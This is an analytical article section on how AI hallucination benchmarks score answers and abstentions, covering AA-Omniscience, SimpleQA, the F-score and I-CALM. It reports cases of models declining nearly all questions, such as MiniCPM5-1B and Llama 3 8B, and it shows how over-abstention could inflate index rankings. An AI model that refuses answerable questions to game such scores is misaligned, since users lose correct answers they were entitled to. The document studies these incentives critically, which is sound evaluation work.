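Something close to the first case has happened on AA-Omniscience. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested MiniCPM5-2B, a small model that attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% right. Its hallucination rate was 22%, well below the 36% of Claude Opus 4.7 in April. But MiniCPM5-2B failed to give a correct answer to 92 of every 100 questions, and 22% of 92 is about 20 wrong answers, about as many as Claude Opus 4.7 gave. Claude Opus 4.7 also gave nearly six times as many correct answers. Artificial Analysis changed its grader between the two tests, but that cannot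 explain such a large gap in accuracy.

Reversals of this kind require a difference in accuracy. When two models are equally accurate, they fail the same number of questions, so the one with the higher hallucination rate must also have the higher error rate. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied at 39% accuracy in the first round, where Jackson and colleagues reported hallucination rates of 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5, or about 39 and 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. The hallucination rate is therefore safest to use when comparing models of similar accuracy.

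### A model that refuses everything scores zero

A model that abstains on every question has a hallucination rate of zero, the best possible score, because it gives no wrong answers. A model that never abstains and gives no partly correct answers has a rate of 100% even if it gets 99 questions right and one wrong.

In early September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate in Jackson and colleagues' benchmark, at 1%, and the next lowest was 12%. OpenBMB, a Chinese laboratory founded by a Tsinghua University research group and the company ModelBest, built it. The model has only one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, compared with about three trillion for Grok 4.

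Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reported that the model declined to answer the vast majority of the questions, which explains its hallucination rate of about 1%. That rate means at most one or two wrong answers per 100 questions, and the model's net score of −1 means that it gave even fewer correct ones. If both figures describe the same behaviour, it answered fewer than one question in 100 correctly.

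The low hallucination rate of OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* confused at least one user, who asked on the model's Hugging Face page why such a small model was beating the leading ones and whether it might be almost ideal for retrieving knowledge. According to the reply, a model of this size could not reliably answer the questions, so it scored well by frequently refusing. For that reason, OpenBMB had not advertised the result, and it recommended reading it together with the answer rate and accuracy.

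MiniCPM5-1B's abstentions still have some value. Other models with fewer than two billion parameters know about as little but attempt a large share of the questions, and Artificial Analysis gave them net scores from −70 to −89. A net score of −70 requires at least 70 wrong answers per 100 questions. Someone who had to ask one of these small models the benchmark questions would be much better off with MiniCPM5-1B, which at least would not mislead them, though its score is not evidence of knowledge.

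Abstaining on every question also earns credit in the company's overall ranking. In version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, a weight of 5%. A model that abstained on every question would get no points for accuracy but all five points for not hallucinating. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would also get five points, all for accuracy. Because accuracy has twice the weight, a model can't reach the top of the index by always abstaining, but doing so can noticeably help a weak model.

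### Partly correct answers

A partly correct answer, such as "25" for the coal-coke question, affects the hallucination rate the same way as an abstention. This is a scoring choice, and other choices would give different results.

Suppose a model gives 50 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 10 partly correct ones, and abstains on 20 questions. There are three ways to treat the partly correct answers:

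| Treatment of partly correct answers | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| As failures that are not wrong (the official formula) | 20 / 50 | 40% |
| As wrong answers | 30 / 50 | 60% |
| As correct answers | 20 / 40 | 50% |

The rate is higher when a more generous grader counts these 10 answers as correct, for the same reason as with newly learned facts. The answers leave the denominator, so the 20 wrong answers become a larger share of what remains.

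The benchmark's own descriptions of the rate lead to all three numbers. The formula in the paper gives 40%, but the sentence introducing it describes the proportion of questions that a model "attempted to answer when it was unable to get the answer correct". This wording would give 60%, because a partly correct answer is an attempt. The launch announcement by Jackson and colleagues described the rate as incorrect answers as a percentage of incorrect answers and abstentions, which omits partly correct answers and gives 50%. The current results page for version 1.1 states the official formula in full, so it is clear how to calculate the published figures.

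How partly correct answers are counted can greatly change the rate of a model that scores low. With 60 correct answers, 2 wrong ones, 3 partly correct ones and 35 abstentions, the official rate is 5%. Counting the three partly correct answers as wrong would raise it to 12.5%. A model that often rounds figures or shortens names could therefore move several places in the ranking under a different rule. Readers cannot make this adjustment because the headline scores do not include the number of partly correct answers.

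### Each model's rate covers different questions

All models take the same test, but each model's hallucination rate covers only the questions it did not answer correctly. In the first round, GPT-5 failed about 3,660 of the 6,000 questions, while Claude 4.5 Haiku, with an accuracy of 16%, failed about 5,040. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate must therefore cover many questions that GPT-5 answered correctly.

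This matters because models may behave differently on hard questions than on easy ones. The comparison between the two models with 10 wrong answers each, one with 80 correct answers and the other with 20, can therefore be misleading. Suppose the 20 questions that the stronger model failed to answer correctly are the hardest in the test, and the weaker model failed them too. Both could have given 10 wrong answers and abstained 10 times on those questions, for a rate of 50% each. The weaker model's overall rate would be 12.5% only because it also abstained on 60 easier questions that the stronger model answered correctly.

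The hardest questions might instead produce the fewest wrong answers, because a model may recognise that it has never seen an obscure case name more easily than it notices that it has misremembered a familiar one. We can't tell from the published rates whether this happens. A fairer comparison would calculate each model's hallucination rate on only the questions that neither model answered correctly. Outside researchers could do this with the public sample of questions, although there might be few that both models failed.

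The rate is also less precise when a model has fewer failures. A model with 68% accuracy fails 960 of the 3,000 questions in version 1.1, so if its hallucination rate is around 50%, the margin of error from chance alone is about three percentage points either way. For a model with 8% accuracy and the same hallucination rate, the margin is about two points.

Faulty questions also make up a larger share of a strong model's failures. Wei and colleagues estimated that 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty. If the same share of the 3,000 questions here were faulty and models failed all of them, they would account for about 9% of failures for a model with 68% accuracy and about 3% for a model with 8% accuracy.

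### The case for counting only failures

These problems may be a reason to prefer the error rate, which has the same denominator for every model and directly measures how often a user would receive a false answer. The argument for the hallucination rate is that it separates how much a model knows from what it does when it does not know, whereas the error rate combines them.

The error rate equals H × (1 − accuracy), so it depends on both the hallucination rate and how many questions the model fails to answer correctly. A developer can halve it by improving the model's knowledge so that it fails half as many questions, or by getting the model to abstain more often so that it gives half as many wrong answers to the questions it fails. The net score also mixes the two effects. On 100 questions, a net score of 20 could come from 57 correct answers and 37 wrong ones, as with GPT-5.5, which is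 a hallucination rate of 86%, or from 20 correct answers and no wrong ones, which is a rate of 0%.

There is some evidence that knowledge and behaviour vary separately. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. If the hallucination rate were just another measure of knowledge, size should have helped with both. In their launch results, Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, had one of the lowest rates, at 51%, and so achieved a better net score than larger and newer models from the Kimi K2 family.

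*KGHaluBench* includes two models with equal knowledge by its measure. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a response that matched the description of the subject 38.8% of the time. But Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated on 30% of all the questions and Gemma-2-9B on 58.7%, so by subtraction they abstained on about 31% and 3%. Of the questions it failed to answer correctly, which is the denominator AA-Omniscience uses, Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated on about 49% and Gemma-2-9B on about 96%.

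For that pair, the error rate would have shown the difference just as well, because the models were equally accurate. The hallucination rate is more useful when accuracy differs. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, while another gets 20 right and 20 wrong and abstains on the other 60. Both have an error rate of 20%, but the first has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never abstains, and the second has a rate of 25%.

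*MedMemoryBench* (2026), which tests how well the memory systems of AI healthcare assistants retain information, also calculates its hallucination rate as the share of incorrectly answered queries in which the model did not refuse, on the grounds that an ideal system should abstain when it cannot determine the answer. It differs in identifying refusals by searching for set phrases, such as a statement that the information is insufficient. An incomplete answer without such a phrase would therefore count as a hallucination if the benchmark marked it incorrect.

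The launch announcement for AA-Omniscience interprets the rate as how often a model guesses when it lacks the required knowledge. This is nearly right, but lucky guesses lower the rate. Suppose a model does not know the answers to 100 questions, guesses on 50 of them and gets 5 right. The denominator excludes those 5 correct answers, so the rate is 45 out of 95, or 47%, although the model guessed half the time. The difference is small here because only one guess in ten was right, roughly the share Kalai and colleagues saw when they instructed gpt-5-thinking-mini to guess on SimpleQA. On yes-or-no questions, half the guesses would be right, and the rate would drop to 25 out of 75, or 33%.

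Some wrong answers are not guesses in the ordinary sense. A model may have learned a false date from its training text and give it with full confidence, and this counts the same in the hallucination rate as an invented date. The rate also doesn't show whether the model abstained on questions it would have got wrong or on ones it could have answered. Measuring that requires a different kind of test.

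Even so, a model's behaviour when it lacks an answer matters in practice. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but low hallucination rates, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may suit systems that can use search engines or other tools. Such a system can look up the answer when the model admits that it does not know, whereas a confident wrong answer gives no sign that a search is needed.

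The rate can also help a buyer whose questions are easier than those in the benchmark. If GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each failed to answer 10 of every 100 of a company's questions correctly, and their hallucination rates from April carried over, GPT-5.5 would give about nine wrong answers and Claude Opus 4.7 about four. Their error rates on AA-Omniscience, 37% and 20%, would greatly overstate both figures. But Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that their groupings of models by knowledge and reliability hold for question sets of different difficulty, so the company would do better to measure the rate on a sample of its own questions.

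## Scores that weigh right answers against wrong ones

A model can get a perfect hallucination rate by refusing every question, or maximize its accuracy by guessing whenever it is unsure. Several scores avoid both extremes by combining right and wrong answers in one number. They differ mainly in their break-even confidence, the chance of being right above which answering scores better on average than abstaining.

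### Penalties and break-even confidence

The simplest combined score gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for an abstention, and deducts k points for a wrong answer. If a model's best guess has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

p − k(1 − p) = p(1 + k) − k

points. An abstention earns zero, so answering pays when

p > k / (1 + k)

A one-point penalty for a wrong answer gives a break-even confidence of 50%, a three-point penalty gives 75%, and a nine-point penalty gives 90%. With no penalty, the score is plain accuracy, so any guess with a chance of being right is worth making.

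Exams penalized wrong answers long before AI benchmarks did. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI mention several Indian entrance exams, the contests of the Mathematical Association of America and earlier versions of the American SAT. The old SAT deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer to a five-option question. Its break-even confidence was therefore 0.25/1.25, or 20%, the same as the chance that a blind guess is right. Blind guessing gained nothing on average, but a student who could rule out even one option still did better on average by guessing.

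In pattern recognition, the same idea is called the reject option. C. K. Chow worked it out in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. Such a machine should refuse to classify a smudged character when the probability of its most likely reading is below a threshold. If a correct reading earns one point, a misreading loses k points and a rejection scores zero, Chow's threshold is also k/(1 + k).

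The size of the penalty determines how a model should behave. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and knows its chances on each. It has a 90% chance of being right on 40 of them, 60% on 20, 40% on another 20 and 10% on the last 20. The table shows its average score under four policies:

| Questions the model answers | Correct | Wrong | Score, k = 0.5 | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
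| All of them | 58 | 42 | 37 | 16 | −68 |
| Those with at least a 40% chance | 56 | 24 | 44 | 32 | −16 |
| Those with at least a 60% chance | 48 | 12 | 42 | 36 | 12 |
| Only those with a 90% chance | 36 | 4 | 34 | 32 | 24 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, but the best policy depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a half-point penalty, the model scores best by answering every question it has at least a 40% chance of getting right. With a one-point penalty, that minimum rises to 60%, and with a three-point penalty, the model should answer only the questions it is most likely to get right.

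The choice of penalty can also reorder real models. The SimpleQA counts that Wei and colleagues published in 2024 give these scores per 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 18.7 | −5.4 | −390 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 7.8 | −22.6 | −509 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 10.9 | −7.2 | −296 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | −4.7 | −14.5 | −171 |

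GPT-4o ranks second of the four on accuracy, third with a half-point penalty for each wrong answer, and last with a one-point penalty. With a nine-point penalty, Claude 3 Haiku ranks first because it rarely attempted an answer, although it answered only one question in twenty correctly.

A model scores above zero only if the share of attempted questions it gets right exceeds the break-even confidence. With a nine-point penalty (k = 9), that share must be more than 90%, and none of the eight models in the 2024 paper reached it. None reached 50% either, so even with a one-point penalty, a program that refused every question would have outscored them all.

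### The net score and the model that refuses everything

AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of one point. Its net score, which Jackson and colleagues introduced as the Omniscience Index, is

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

where c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted responses. A score of 100 means that every answer was correct, −100 that every answer was wrong, and 0 that right and wrong answers were equally common. The break-even confidence is 50%. This suits a user for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. It is too lenient for someone checking drug doses and probably too strict for someone collecting ideas to look up later.

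A model that refuses every question scores zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this score would have ranked it 4th of the 36 models at launch, ahead of GPT-5 and most other leading models of the time, but add that no model behaved this way. The model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

MiniCPM5-1B, a small model that declined the vast majority of questions in 2026, got a net score of −1, which is higher than GPT-5's score of about −10, calculated from its launch figures.

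A better defence of the score is that a model that answered no questions could have placed fourth because 33 of the 36 models did not give more correct answers than incorrect ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, a user would have lost nothing by replacing any of those 33 with a model that never answers. The objection then applies to the assumption about harm, not to the formula. It also matters less now for the top models. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

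Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct half a point instead of a whole one. The break-even confidence would drop to 0.5/1.5, or 33%. A model that answered everything and got half right would score 25 instead of 0. A model that refused everything would still score 0, so it would outscore only models that gave more than twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

The change would have reordered some of the launch results. GPT-5 gave about 39 correct and 49 wrong answers per 100 questions, and Claude 4.5 Haiku gave 16 and 22. With a full-point penalty for each wrong answer, Claude 4.5 Haiku scores higher, at about −6 against −10. With a half-point penalty, GPT-5 scores higher, at about 14 against 5. The two would tie at a penalty of about 0.83 points, where GPT-5's 23 extra correct answers offset its roughly 28 extra wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus, the overall winner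 at launch, would have stayed ahead of Grok 4 and GPT-5 with either penalty.

Other recent benchmarks penalize wrong answers more heavily. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) introduces GAMUT, which checks longer responses against a list of required facts. A response earns one point for each fact it states correctly, half a point for each it states imprecisely and nothing for each it omits. It loses two points for each fact it contradicts. The total is divided by the number of facts on the list, with contradicted facts counted twice. A response that gets nine of ten facts right and omits the tenth scores 9/10, or 0.90. If it contradicts the tenth instead, it scores (9 − 2)/(9 + 2), or 0.64.

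Because of the double counting, GAMUT's break-even confidence rises with the response's current score, s. On a long list it is about (2 + s)/(3 + s), which is 67% when the score is zero and close to 75% when the response is nearly perfect. Half credit for imprecise facts also encourages a model to name a plant's genus when it is unsure of the species. The net score gives no credit for such an answer.

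### Stating the confidence target in the question

All these penalties share a weakness if the model is not told about them. In the 100-question example, the model can get the best score in every column only if it is told which column applies. The AA-Omniscience prompt does not include this information.

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI proposes adding the rule to each question. The instruction would name a confidence target t and tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing and a mistake would lose t/(1 − t) points. This is the break-even formula in reverse, since setting k/(1 + k) equal to t and solving for k gives

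k = t / (1 − t)

A target of 50% therefore has a penalty of one point, and a target of 90% has a penalty of nine. The paper gives a penalty of two for a target of 75%, but its own formula gives three. A two-point penalty matches a target of 67%, so a model that followed the stated 75% target would withhold some answers worth giving. A target of zero is the same as ordinary accuracy scoring, and the model would be instructed to make its best guess, as in an exam.

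The ideal penalty would match the harm a mistake does, but that harm varies with the question, the application and the user, so developers are unlikely to agree on one figure. Kalai and colleagues argue that stating the confidence target makes agreement less important, because a grader can apply even an arbitrary or random target objectively. A single model could then be the best at every target. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains more often wins under some settings and one that answers more often wins under others, unless one of them is always right.

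They would add these targets to the main benchmarks, such as SWE-bench. Under a 75% target, a model less than 75% confident in its software fix would score higher on average by saying it was unsure than by submitting the fix.

Researchers can also test a model's judgement by varying the target. They can ask the same questions with targets of, say, 50%, 75% and 90%, and check whether the model withholds more answers as the target rises and whether the answers it still gives are right often enough to meet it. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. It doesn't require the model to state a numerical confidence, but it works only if models adjust to a stated penalty, which needs to be tested by experiment.

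Scoring against a stated target still penalizes all errors equally, so a date that is one day off loses as many points as an invented court case. Kalai and colleagues accept this as a practical compromise. They call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy" but consider it better than a simple split into right and wrong.

### Precision when answering and the F-score

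SimpleQA's own results use two other scores. Wei and colleagues call the first "correct given attempted". It is precision when answering, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions attempted:

precision = c / (c + i)

Precision measures how far a user can trust the answers a model gives. It does not count abstentions, so a model that answers one question correctly and refuses the rest scores 100%.

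The break-even confidence is the model's current precision. If the model has been right on 80% of the questions it attempted, an answer with a 70% chance of being right lowers its expected precision, and one with a 90% chance raises it. The break-even confidence therefore rises as the model becomes more selective. In the example with 100 questions, precision increases from 58% when the model answers everything to 70%, 80% and 90% as it answers fewer questions. The most cautious policy scores highest, although it gives up 22 correct answers.

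An older experiment shows that a method can have higher precision than another but a lower penalty score. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, compared ways of getting a model to withhold doubtful answers. They reported precision, which they call reliable accuracy, and effective reliability, which is the net score without the factor of 100. One method confronts the model with conflicting answers written by other models and makes it abstain if it usually changes its answer. With ChatGPT on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, this method had a precision of 94.7% and an effective reliability of 0.306. Another method, which collects feedback from the same model playing several subject experts, had a lower precision, 84.1%, but a higher effective reliability, 0.436. These figures imply that ChatGPT answered only about a third of the questions with the first method and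 about two thirds with the second.

The F-score tries to correct for this by combining precision with accuracy. It comes from information retrieval, where it balances the share of a search's results that are relevant against the share of all relevant documents that the search found. On SimpleQA it is the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. With n for the number of abstentions, it simplifies to

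F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

The F-score penalises abstention, since a model that refuses every question has no correct answers and scores zero. But it penalises wrong answers only lightly. Wei and colleagues give the example of a model that attempts every question and gets 30% right, for an F-score of 30%. A model that is right on 80% of the questions it attempts can match that score by answering only 19% of all questions correctly. The first model gives 70 wrong answers per 100 questions and the second about 5. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives them net scores of −40 and about +14.

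Adam Kalai pointed out to Wei and colleagues that the F-score rewards guessing whenever a model is at least 50% sure. The real break-even confidence is lower still. When a model answers a question it would have skipped, the denominator grows by one, because the formula counts an attempt twice and an abstention once. The numerator grows by two if the answer is right, so by 2p on average. The score rises when 2p is greater than the current ratio of numerator to denominator, which is F itself. Answering therefore pays when

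p > F / 2

The break-even confidence is half of F, so it is never above 50% and is far lower for weak models. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4% on SimpleQA, so any additional answer with a better than 19% chance of being right would have raised its score. For GPT-4o mini, with an F-score of 8.6%, the threshold was about 4%. The F-score therefore encourages weaker models to guess more. In the example with 100 questions, the F-score is highest, at 62%, when the model answers every question on which it has at least a 40% chance of being right. A half-point penalty favours the same policy.

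The F-score has critics in other fields too. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, argues that it rests on flawed assumptions and is unsuitable in most of the contexts where researchers use it. Its particular defect for comparing chatbots is that how much a wrong answer lowers the score depends on how well the model is already doing. A penalty score instead uses an explicit deduction for each wrong answer, which is the same for every model.

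### What the Intelligence Index rewards

The Intelligence Index has a similar defect, because its price for a wrong answer also depends on the model's existing results. With accuracy A and hallucination rate H written as fractions, the weights of 10% and 5% that Artificial Analysis uses in version 5.0 mean that AA-Omniscience contributes

10A + 5(1 − H)

points to a model's total, out of a possible 15. Artificial Analysis does not publish a break-even confidence for this combination, but it follows from the weights if the raw percentages enter the index.

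That assumption is probably right. The company's methodology describes a conversion only for AA-Briefcase, whose results are ratings on a different scale. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of model designs, also converts only that rating when recalculating the four category scores from the published results. For Mistral Large 4, the recalculated scores average 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. Raschka warns against reconstructing totals from the category scores, because ratings and rounding can cause small differences, but such a close match would be surprising if the other percentages were also converted.

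Suppose a model replaces one abstention with an answer on a test of N questions. A right answer raises accuracy by 1/N. It also removes a question from the denominator of the hallucination rate, which therefore rises by H/((1 − A)N). A wrong answer leaves accuracy unchanged and raises the hallucination rate by 1/((1 − A)N). For a large test, the average effect on the index is positive when

p × [10 − 5H/(1 − A)] > (1 − p) × 5/(1 − A)

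Multiplying both sides by (1 − A)/5 and solving for p gives the break-even confidence:

p > 1 / (2(1 − A) + (1 − H))

For a model with 60% accuracy and a 30% hallucination rate, the break-even confidence, at which answering and abstaining score the same, is 1/(0.8 + 0.7), or 67%. This is equivalent to a penalty of two points for a wrong answer. A model that refuses everything starts with a break-even confidence of 33%, equivalent to a penalty of half a point. Higher accuracy and a higher hallucination rate both raise the break-even confidence. Only the ratio of the index's two weights affects it, so the result is the same for the earlier versions that used 8% and 4%.

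If H is greater than 2(1 − A), the break-even confidence exceeds 100%. Replacing an abstention with even a correct answer then lowers the combined score, because the increase in the hallucination rate lowers the score more than the gain in accuracy raises it. This can happen only if the model's accuracy is above 50%, since H cannot exceed 100%.

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September on the original version of the benchmark and reported 67.2% accuracy, the highest so far, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The table compares it with other models. Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published accuracy, hallucination rate or net score. The break-even confidence uses the current weights throughout.

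| Model | Benchmark version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | 2(1 − A) | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67.2% | 72.6% | 65.6% | 108% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 86% | 86% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65.4% | 63.6% | 69.2% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Original | 61% | 62%* | 78% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 69%* | 64% | 105% |
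| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59%* | 11% | 83% | 58% |

Claude Fable 5.1 is over the line on both versions, and only a very unlikely combination of rounding errors could change that for version 1.1. GPT-5.5 is exactly on the line, so rounding determines which side it falls on. Claude Fable 5 is just outside. The figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from the accuracy and net score on the August results page of Jackson and colleagues. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gave a hallucination rate of 50%. Both figures are well below the 78% at which the problem begins.

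The index can favor one model over another even when their net scores are equal. Claude Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers per 100 questions than the previous Claude Fable model and about 1.8 more wrong ones, so both had a net score of 43. With the current weights, however, the newer model would contribute about 8.1 points to the index and the older one 8.4.

On the 3,000 questions of version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 gave about 2,040 right answers and 660 wrong ones, and the other 300 were abstentions or partly correct. If the model learned all 300 missing answers and kept its 660 mistakes, its accuracy would rise to 78% and its net score from 46 to 56. But its hallucination rate would reach 100%, because wrong answers would be its only failures, and its contribution to the index would fall from about 8.4 points to 7.8. The loss of about half a point is small but not negligible, since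 the model's two highest effort settings are only one point apart on the whole index, at 49 and 50, on Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page.

New knowledge would seldom take this form. More than two thirds of Claude Fable 5.1's failures are wrong answers, so new facts would probably correct many of them. If the model learned a random selection of the answers it lacks, its hallucination rate would stay about the same and its index score would rise with its accuracy. The formula also gives developers little reason to hide answers that a model is sure of, since the most Claude Fable 5.1 could gain by doing so is less than a hundredth of a point.

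The incentive to withhold answers that are probably right is larger. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 declined 600 questions on which it had a 60% chance of being right. It would lose 360 correct answers and avoid 240 wrong ones, so its net score would fall from 46 to 42. But its hallucination rate would fall from 69% to 32%, and its contribution to the index would rise from 8.4 to 9.0 points. The more cautious version would rank higher, yet it would be worse for a user who considers a wrong answer as harmful as a right one is valuable.

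## Does a model abstain on the questions it would get wrong?

The hallucination rate, the net score and the other measures so far depend only on how many responses receive each grade, not on which questions the model declined. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate by declining the questions it would get wrong, or simply by declining often.

### Two models with the same grades

Suppose two models each answer 45 of 100 questions correctly, answer 15 incorrectly, and abstain on 40. One abstains only on questions it would have got wrong. The other abstains on questions picked at random. Three quarters of the answers it gives are right, so it would have got about 30 of those 40 right too.

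| | Careful model | Random model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 15 |
| Abstentions that avoided a wrong answer | 40 | 10 |
| Abstentions that withheld a correct answer | 0 | 30 |
| Hallucination rate | 27% | 27% |
| Net score | 30 | 30 |
| Accuracy if it answered everything | 45% | 75% |

The random model could answer many more questions correctly than the careful one, but it withholds two fifths of those correct answers. If it answered everything, it would give 25 wrong answers and never abstain, so its hallucination rate would be 100%. Withholding 40 answers at random cuts the rate to 27%, although the answers it still gives are no more reliable. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about the error rate, which random withholding lowers without improving any decision.

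When the careful model abstains, the user knows that its answer would have been wrong and that a search is worthwhile, but the user learns nothing about the question when the random model abstains.

### Forcing an answer to the skipped questions

One way to tell such models apart is to go back to the skipped questions and demand an answer. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, built a test with two stages. The model first answers or abstains, and after each abstention it must give its best guess. The guesses show what the abstentions prevented. Two shares summarise the result:

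- errors caught = wrong answers withheld ÷ all wrong answers, given or withheld
- correct answers kept = correct answers given ÷ all correct answers, given or withheld

Adding the two shares and subtracting 1 gives a score called J. It equals the abstention rate on questions the model would get wrong minus the abstention rate on questions it would get right. The careful model abstains on 40 of the 55 questions it would get wrong (73%) and answers all the questions it would get right, so its J is 0.73. The random model abstains on 40% of the questions it would get wrong and answers 60% of those it would get right, so its J is zero. A model that abstains on every question also scores zero, because it avoids every error but gives no correct answers.

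Kalai and colleagues told gpt-5-thinking-mini to guess instead of abstaining on SimpleQA, which allows a rough estimate of the same kind. If the answers the model already gave stayed the same, it had abstained on about 73% of the questions it would have got wrong, but also on about 27% of those it would have got right. That gives a J of 0.46, well above the 0 expected from random abstention.

Zong and colleagues used their test to evaluate a three-part prompt, also called I-CALM. The first part is an instruction to state confidence. The second is a scoring rule that gives one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for "I don't know", so answering has the higher expected score only when the model is more than 70% likely to be right. The third is a list of five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. The table compares this prompt with a simpler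 instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The questions come from PopQA, a benchmark with many obscure subjects.

| Model | Prompt | Questions answered | Errors caught | Correct answers kept | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Simple | 29.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Simple | 70.4% | 47.0% | 83.6% | 0.31 |
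| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 50.1% | 87.9% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | Simple | 0.2% | 100.0% | 0.6% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 68.5% | 80.5% | 0.49 |

With the simple prompt, 22% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong, against 36% with I-CALM, so precision alone would favour the simple prompt. But the forced guesses show that the simple prompt also made the model withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right. Llama 3 8B refused practically every question.

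Much of the I-CALM prompt's benefit came from asking for a confidence figure. When Zong and colleagues removed that request, GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of the questions and its J fell from 0.44 to 0.30. Removing the payoffs made the model less cautious. It answered 76% of the questions, and its J fell to 0.33.

GPT-5 mini responded to a larger reward for abstaining but not to a larger penalty for wrong answers. Raising the penalty from 1 point to 100 should have made the model abstain unless it was more than 99% sure, but it continued to abstain on about 48% of the questions it would have got wrong. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40 increased that share to 78%. Even then, the model answered two thirds of the questions it would have got right, although abstaining earned more than any answer could.

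*When Should LLMs Abstain?* tested eleven models on multiple-choice questions. Under its main method, only 31% of abstentions fell on questions that the same model got wrong when it had to answer. But the models got 13% of all the questions wrong, so random abstentions would have fallen on errors 13% of the time. The averages imply that the method caught about 29% of errors and kept about 90% of correct answers, for a J of about 0.2. The results should be read with some caution, because Mistral 7B, a small, old model, scores within half a point of GPT-5.5 when both are forced to answer.

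Forcing a model to answer questions it abstained on can make a sensible abstention look like a mistake, because the model may guess correctly by luck. Luck matters little when the answer is an obscure name, but a blind guess on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time.

### Matched coverage and the accuracy-rejection curve

Models are hard to compare by error rate when they answer very different numbers of questions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has the lower error rate, but the second might also be right 99% of the time if it gave only its most confident answers.

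To fix this, a researcher can compare the models at the same coverage, which is the share of questions answered. The researcher ranks the second model's answers by confidence and drops the least confident until it, too, answers only 5% of the questions. Confidence can be a figure in the model's output, the probability the model assigns to its own words, or the agreement among several of its answers to the same question.

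Repeating this at every level of coverage produces an accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share dropped. For the model in the earlier example of penalties, whose confidence on each of 100 questions matched its chance of being right, the curve rises from 58% with no answers dropped to 90% with 60 dropped. If its confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would stay flat at 58%. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, about 0.80 for this model and 0.58 for the flat curve.

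The area still depends on how many questions a model can answer correctly, so it should be read alongside the model's accuracy. Comparing different models at matched coverage has the same limitation. It can't separate the careful model from the random one, because both answer 60 questions and get 15 wrong. Abstaining prevents 40 of the 55 errors the careful model would otherwise make, and 10 of the random model's 25.

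Zhang and colleagues used this kind of accounting to examine TruthRL, a method that trains a model by giving it one point for a correct answer, zero for an abstention and minus one for a wrong answer. They compared it with the original model, before TruthRL training, plus an external filter that withheld answers to the questions where the model's repeated answers varied most in meaning. When both answered the same share of questions, the TruthRL models made fewer errors. But 84.3% of the questions they skipped were ones the original model got wrong, about the same as the filter's 84.6%. TruthRL improved the models' answers but not their selection of which questions to skip. The experiment covered three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

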